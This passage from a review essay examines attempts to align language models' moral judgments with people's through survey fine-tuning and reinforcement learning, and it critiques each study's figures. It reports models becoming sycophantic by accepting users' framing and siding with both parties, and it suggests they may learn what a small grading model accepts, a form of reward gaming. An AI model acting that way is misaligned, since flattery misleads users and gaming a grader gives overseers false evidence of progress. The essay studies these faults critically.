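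Asking the model directly how people's answers would differ worked better in one respect. Ziaei had GPT-4o estimate the share of people with a given profile who would choose each answer, then drew one answer at random according to those shares. On a subset of the test, the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.63 to 0.57, and the answers about wife-beating became about as varied as people's. But the overall spread ratio rose too far, from 0.61 to 1.34, and exact matches with people's answers fell from 51.2% to 39.5%. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when a model stops giving everybody the most popular answer, so the drop isn't necessarily a fault.

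### Helping one group at another's expense

Czolgowski and Iyasele tried to correct models where their answers differed most from people's. They divided survey respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, then asked models to answer the question about God 100 times as a member of each group. For each of two models, they picked the five groups it represented worst. The five groups for Bielik-11B were all American, and those for Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, were all Chinese.

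They fine-tuned each model on its five groups' most common answers to about 200 other questions, none about religion. Bielik was trained on 1,180 examples and Qwen on 1,003. The table shows the change in distance between the model's answers and people's answers on the question about God, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Groups | Bielik-11B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| The five groups used in training | −0.058 | +0.082 |
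| Other American groups | +0.008 | −0.047 |
| Slovak groups | −0.032 | −0.001 |
| Other Chinese groups | +0.077 | +0.085 |

Bielik moved closer to all five of its target groups, by 17% on average. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that it learned how Americans of certain backgrounds tend to answer, and applied this to a question it hadn't seen. This is doubtful, because Bielik moved further from half of the other American groups, and closer to 20 of the 23 Slovak groups without any Slovak training data. A simpler explanation is that it started giving higher numbers for every group. This would bring it closer to Americans and Slovaks, whose average answers are 6.7 and 6.4, but further from the Chinese, whose average is 2.8. After training, the five groups that Bielik represented worst were all Chinese.

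Averaged over all 63 groups, the distance rose slightly for both models, by about 0.01 for Bielik and 0.02 for Qwen. Czolgowski and Iyasele say that the training redistributed bias instead of removing it. If anything, that description is too favorable, because the average distance increased.

Qwen's failure is harder to explain. It had greatly overestimated how religious Chinese people are, and after training on Chinese answers it did so even more. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that the model was too small to learn the pattern, or that earlier training on human ratings had made it less likely to call God unimportant. They tested neither idea. Perhaps the most common Chinese answers to the other questions were high numbers, and the model learned to give high numbers.

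The two 2026 studies seem to conflict. Survey training reduced the average distance between the model's answers and people's answers for Ziaei's fine-tuned Tulu, but slightly increased it for both of Czolgowski and Iyasele's models. Both studies use Wasserstein distance, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the conflict, although the sizes of their results aren't comparable because Ziaei doesn't divide the distance by the length of the scale. The training data is a better explanation. Ziaei used 100,000 individual answers from all 12 countries, whereas Czolgowski and Iyasele used about a thousand typical answers from five groups in one country, and nothing in that data would stop the model's answers for other countries from drifting. Czolgowski and Iyasele also tested only one question.

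The measures limit what each study could find. Ziaei doesn't report how the distance changed in each country, so gains in some countries could hide losses in others. Czolgowski and Iyasele report no spread ratio, so their training may also have made the answers within each group more alike.

### From survey answers to moral dilemmas

Even a model that predicted survey answers perfectly might judge particular cases differently from the people surveyed. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, checked how closely people's survey answers are connected to their judgments of particular cases. They gave 65 Vietnamese respondents ten kinds of survey question along with matching dilemmas. For example, they paired a question about the importance of religion with a dilemma about a company's plan to replace religious holidays with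 days off that employees choose.

People's survey answers were significantly related to their choices in the dilemmas for six of the ten topics. With only 65 respondents, Dang and colleagues could easily have missed weaker relationships in the other four. But one would expect a loose connection, since a devout employee, for example, might support the holiday plan because it lets colleagues of other faiths take their own festivals off.

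Models' survey answers also seem only loosely connected to their choices in dilemmas. Dang and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B without fine-tuning them. All three gave more secular and more individualistic answers to the dilemmas than to direct survey questions. Correcting such a model's survey answers might therefore do little to change its choices in dilemmas.

None of the four fine-tuning experiments tested whether the training improved agreement with people's judgments of moral dilemmas. Ramezani and Xu came closest by comparing their model with English speakers' ratings of short statements. Agreement fell after fine-tuning, but the raters came from a different population from the people surveyed. MET-D trained on dilemmas built from survey questions, but its expected answers came from invented characters, not from the people surveyed. A direct test would train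 a model on survey answers from, say, Georgia and the Netherlands, give it the story of a daughter who put her father in a care home, and compare its verdicts with those of Georgian and Dutch readers.

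## Rewarding moral reasoning with reinforcement learning

In most of the fine-tuning experiments, models learned from answers supplied by others. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. The method has made models much better at mathematics, because a program can check whether a solution is correct. Three teams that tried it on moral reasoning in 2025 and 2026 produced small models that were more faithful to a theory, more thorough or more decisive. None tested whether the models' judgments had moved closer to people's.

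### Where the score comes from

No program can check whether a verdict on the daughter who put her father in a care home is right. Researchers therefore need another source for the score, and the source they choose determines what the model learns.

Researchers can pick an ethical theory and reward the verdicts it recommends. The model then learns to apply that theory, or at least to imitate whoever worked out its verdicts. Researchers can also have a language model grade the answers. That trains the model to write whatever the judge grades highly, which could include a confident tone or a familiar structure as well as sound arguments.

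The reward can also come from people's ratings, as it does for most chatbots. The model then learns to give replies that raters like. If each reply has a single reward, training can make the model choose the same reply almost every time, even when raters are split 60–40. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes replacing the single reward with a set of reward functions, each of which trains its own model. The share of functions that favor one reply over another should match the share of raters who do. If 60% of raters wanted to reassure the daughter, about 60% of the functions would favor a reassuring reply. This preserves the disagreement without requiring information about raters' groups, though someone still has to decide which model answers her.

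### Rewarding fidelity to a theory

In *MoralReason*, first posted in November 2025, An and Du (2026) rewarded a model for following one moral theory. They started from MoralChoice, a dataset of dilemmas with two options each, and kept the 680 cases on which human annotators had disagreed. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her end her life. They had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through every case as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and used its choices as the correct answers for each theory.

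An and Du trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for each theory. They used 119 cases on which the theories disagreed. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the theory's option, and lost 1 point for choosing the other option or 3 for being unclear. It could earn up to 2 more points for using words typical of the theory. The test used 50 further cases and a prompt that mentioned no theory. The score for a theory $f$ was

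$$\tilde{s}_f = \frac{e^{s_f/\tau}}{\sum_g e^{s_g/\tau}}$$

where $s_f$ is roughly the share of cases in which the model chose the option that $f$ recommends, the sum runs over all three theories, and $\tau$ controls how much the formula magnifies differences. The three scores add up to 1.

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
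| Rewarded for utilitarian answers | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Rewarded for deontological answers | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Rewarding virtue ethics brought no improvement. An and Du think this is because the model already leaned that way.

The utilitarian score of 0.964 depends on $\tau$ and isn't a share of cases, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model almost always followed utilitarianism. If $\tau$ were 0.2, the model would have followed utilitarianism about 80 percentage points more often than it followed the other theories. If $\tau$ were 0.1, a lead of about 40 points would produce the same score, and the deontological model's lead over utilitarianism would be only 9 points. Each score is also the model's best at any point in training, measured on the same 50 test cases, so the scores are probably too optimistic. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then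 got worse.

The test cases come from the same dataset as the training cases and have the same format, although An and Du call them "out-of-distribution". A model could do well on them with a shortcut. Claude's utilitarian reasoning picked the first option in 58.5% of all 680 cases, and its deontological reasoning did so in 74.7%. So where the theories disagreed, the utilitarian answer was usually the second option, which is often the more drastic one, such as killing a wounded enemy instead of refusing to. A model that had only learned to choose the second option would have got a good utilitarian score. Swapping the order of the options would show whether this happened.

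Even if the model really did learn to reason as a utilitarian, it would be following a theory, which is different from agreeing with people. The human annotators' answers showed only that people disagree about these cases. When a case divides people evenly, a model that always gives the utilitarian verdict contradicts half of them. The gap between its verdicts and theirs is 0.5, the same as for a model that always gives the opposite verdict or perfectly follows any other theory that picks one option.

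Fidelity to an ethical framework is still useful when someone asks for a utilitarian's opinion, but Rao and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could already follow an ethical policy stated in its prompt. A model trained with An and Du's method also gives utilitarian answers to people who didn't ask for them.

### Rewarding thoroughness

A reward can also leave the verdict open and score the reasoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, rewarded models for covering the points on the philosophers' lists in MoReBench. For the daughter, such a list might include her father's wishes, the loss of her income and the possibility of paid help at home. Each point has a weight $w_i$, which is negative for things that an answer should avoid. If $j_i$ is 1 when an answer contains point $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

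$$r = \frac{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i j_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i} - \frac{\sum_{w_i<0} |w_i| j_i}{\sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|}$$

In principle, an answer that condemned the daughter and one that excused her could both get full marks.

GPT-5 normally grades MoReBench, but training requires so many grades that using GPT-5 would be too expensive. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, to imitate GPT-5's grades. It matched them 87% of the time on everyday dilemmas, but only 69% of the time on dilemmas that require reasoning from a named theory, such as care ethics.

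The best of five training methods raised the average score on the everyday dilemmas from 0.37 to 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.45 to 0.72 for Llama 3.1 8B. The team seems to have used the small judge both to train the models and to score them afterward, so part of the gain may come from the models learning what that judge tends to accept.

Four of the methods maximize reward. The other, FlowRL, is designed to keep a range of high-scoring answers. Zhang and colleagues had expected it to suit moral questions better, since these often have several defensible answers. FlowRL scored 0.61 and 0.60. The team also plotted 500 high-scoring answers to each of several questions and found that moral answers clustered more tightly than mathematical ones. They conclude that training on moral questions doesn't inherently require methods that preserve diversity.

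An example in the paper makes that conclusion less reassuring. A fashion blogger has to decide whether to praise a bad dress in return for career opportunities. The paper summarises six answers from models trained in three different ways, and all six give the pros and cons of both options, then recommend an honest but constructive review and a private message to the brand. Every answer to a question was scored against the same list, so it is not surprising that the best-scoring answers resemble one another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings depend on how they defined the reward. The advice is sensible, and perhaps most people would give it, but the experiment didn't test whether people agree about the blogger as much as the models' answers do.

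In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), models receive a higher reward for replies that cover more distinct perspectives. Small models trained this way covered the perspectives better than larger models such as GPT-OSS 20B. But the perspectives came from text that a version of ChatGPT had generated, not from a survey, so a reply could cover all of them and still omit a view that is common in Mongolia, for example.

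### A model that judges its own arguments

In October 2026, Google DeepMind published the most informative of these experiments, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026). The researchers started from the idea that a model that argues well is more likely to judge well. They rewarded the model for good arguments and then tested its judgment separately.

The dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, found 185 candidates and translated each into formal logic, with one statement for the situation and one for each of two duties. A logic program then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 dilemmas passed. Without this check, the model being trained might have earned rewards by proposing an easy compromise.

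However, the check covers only the translation. The instructions suggested writing conflicting duties as a statement and its negation, which can never both be true. A dilemma could therefore pass even if the character in the novel had a third option.

Each dilemma appeared with five ethical lenses: Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. This made 780 prompts. Training then repeated the following steps:

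1. Gemma 4 4B, the small model in training, writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. The same model compares every pair of answers and decides which is better argued. It sees each of the 28 pairs in both orders, and if its preference changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.
3. A statistical model converts the wins and ties into a strength for each answer, and a penalty for length gives the final reward $r_i$.
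4. Training makes an answer more likely if it beat the average of the other seven, and less likely if it fell short:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

These updates applied only to the visible answer, not to the reasoning that the model writes before it.

The scheme depends on the model being a decent judge of arguments. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested this on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated. When the small model chose the same argument in both orders, it matched people's preference 78.5% of the time, rising to 93.3% where that preference was strongest. But it failed to settle on a winner in a third of the pairs, compared with about a tenth for the 31B model. These figures measure agreement about argument quality, which is different from agreement about right and wrong. Someone can think the case against the daughter is better argued and still believe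 she did nothing wrong.

Training changed the model's style in much the same way under all five lenses. The model wrote shorter sentences, used "because" and "though" less, and used "must" and "should" more. The increase in "must" and "should" was largest under care ethics, at 49%, and smallest under Kantian ethics, at 24%, even though care ethics is supposed to be the less legalistic of the two. Much of the increase is explained by longer answers.

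### More decisive, but no better at judging

The researchers then gave the model three tests they had not used in training. The first used the ambiguous MoralChoice cases, which An and Du had also started from, and presented the options in both orders. The second used 1,391 posts from people seeking advice and told each conflict from both sides to detect sycophancy, much as Sachdeva and van Nuenen had recommended. The third asked the model to choose the moral of a fable from five answers.

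As an alternative to training, they also tried putting four worked examples in the original model's prompt. Some examples were chosen at random and others to discourage the faults each test measures. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Original model | After training | Four chosen examples | Four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with the order of the options | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
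| Sides with the narrator in both versions | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 | 48.8 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 | 81.4 |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5 | 6.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | | |

Training halved the reversals and made the advice far more direct, but it barely affected sycophancy. After training, the model still sided with both parties in 44% of the conflicts. Unless most people would excuse both parties, at least one of those two verdicts contradicts the majority. The model also became slightly more willing to accept the user's framing. If the daughter wrote that she had "no choice", such a model would be a little more likely to base its verdict on that claim, even though she could have chosen differently and lost her job.

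De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the premise in the user's message because it is the easiest one available. They haven't tested this explanation.

The framing figures are only a rough guide. The small model produced them by grading its own replies. When the 31B model graded the same replies, the original model accepted the user's framing in 54.3% of cases, compared with 5.2% under the small model's grading. The trained model accepted it in 58.6%. Acceptance rose under both graders, but neither has been checked against human judges. The fable result does not depend on a grader, but the drop was only three points, and finding the moral of a story is partly a test of reading comprehension.

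The comparison with worked examples is somewhat unfair to training. The chosen examples came from the same datasets as the tests and demonstrated the desired behavior, whereas training used dilemmas from novels. The large drop in sycophancy with the chosen examples is therefore unsurprising. The random examples are a fairer comparison, and even they reduced reversals more than training did. This kind of consistency is evidently easy to produce, so it is poor evidence of good judgment.

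The examples also had drawbacks. Without them, the model called 5 of 587 clear MoralChoice cases impossible to resolve. That number rose to 32 with the chosen examples and 103 with the random ones. The chosen examples also cut the share of replies containing emotional validation from 98.1% to 3.7%. The advice test counts validation as a form of sycophancy, but the daughter might reasonably want some.

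Of two further training runs, one used model-invented dilemmas instead of the novels, and the other rewarded the model's private reasoning as well as its visible answers. Both reduced reversals about as much as the main run did, and both left the model slightly more sycophantic than the main run had. So neither the novels nor the restriction to visible answers explains why consistency improved but judgment didn't. The model also became less consistent as a judge of arguments. Its preference changed with the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs after training, up from 29.9% before.

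These results come from one small model, with one run of each kind, English prompts and four nineteenth-century Western novels. A larger model might do better, since the 31B model was a much more consistent judge and would presumably have given a less noisy reward. The experiment can't show whether care ethics helped or hurt, because training mixed all five lenses and the researchers tested only the combined result.

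### Teaching models the reasons behind principles

Developers of the largest chatbots also want their models to reason well about values, and they have begun to put more weight on understanding and less on obeying particular rules. OpenAI's Model Spec has moved in this direction. When OpenAI introduced it in 2024, it planned to give the document as guidelines to the people who train models on human ratings, and to explore how far models could learn from the text directly. The October 2026 revision is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

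According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), "care" here means paying attention to the situation of everyone affected, respecting the norms of the society or profession concerned, and producing dependable work. This is not quite the same as care ethics. The daughter's father would certainly count as affected, but the relevant norms are harder to identify, because a duty that nearly everyone accepts in Georgia has little support in the Netherlands.

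The Spec also limits how far a model should act on its own judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked but should leave the decision to them. It could ask the daughter whether her father is lonely, but it shouldn't conclude on her behalf that she will regret the move. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model should also avoid telling people what it thinks they want to hear, the fault the DeepMind experiment failed to reduce.

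Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude goes further in this direction. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec, which he thinks still consists of principles and rules for action. Two of his criticisms of the Spec bear on moral disagreement. He thinks many of its new examples have obvious answers and so do little to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also thinks the passages about kindness and loving humanity, which OpenAI removed as matters of style, were about more than style.

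In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI cautions that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level. This is a fair worry, and training a model to act with care doesn't entirely avoid it, because someone still has to decide which replies about the father count as caring before training can reward them.

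Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, used fine-tuning instead of rewards to train models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on explanations of why a reply is wrong. They wanted the models to recognise that a polite suggestion to donate a boat so that immigrants can go home expresses the same prejudice as an open threat. They report that the models became better at correcting morally wrong replies, including in kinds of task not used in training. Their tests covered social bias, toxic language and unsafe requests, but not cases on which people disagree.

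OpenAI's update offers no evidence yet that teaching values brings a model's moral judgments closer to those of different groups of people. The company says it is exploring new training methods and will share results later, and that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Its earlier survey comes closest to measuring agreement. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants largely agreed with the Spec as it then stood. But people can agree with a principle and still disagree about how it applies to a case. People who disagree about whether the daughter should have taken her father in could all endorse acting with care.
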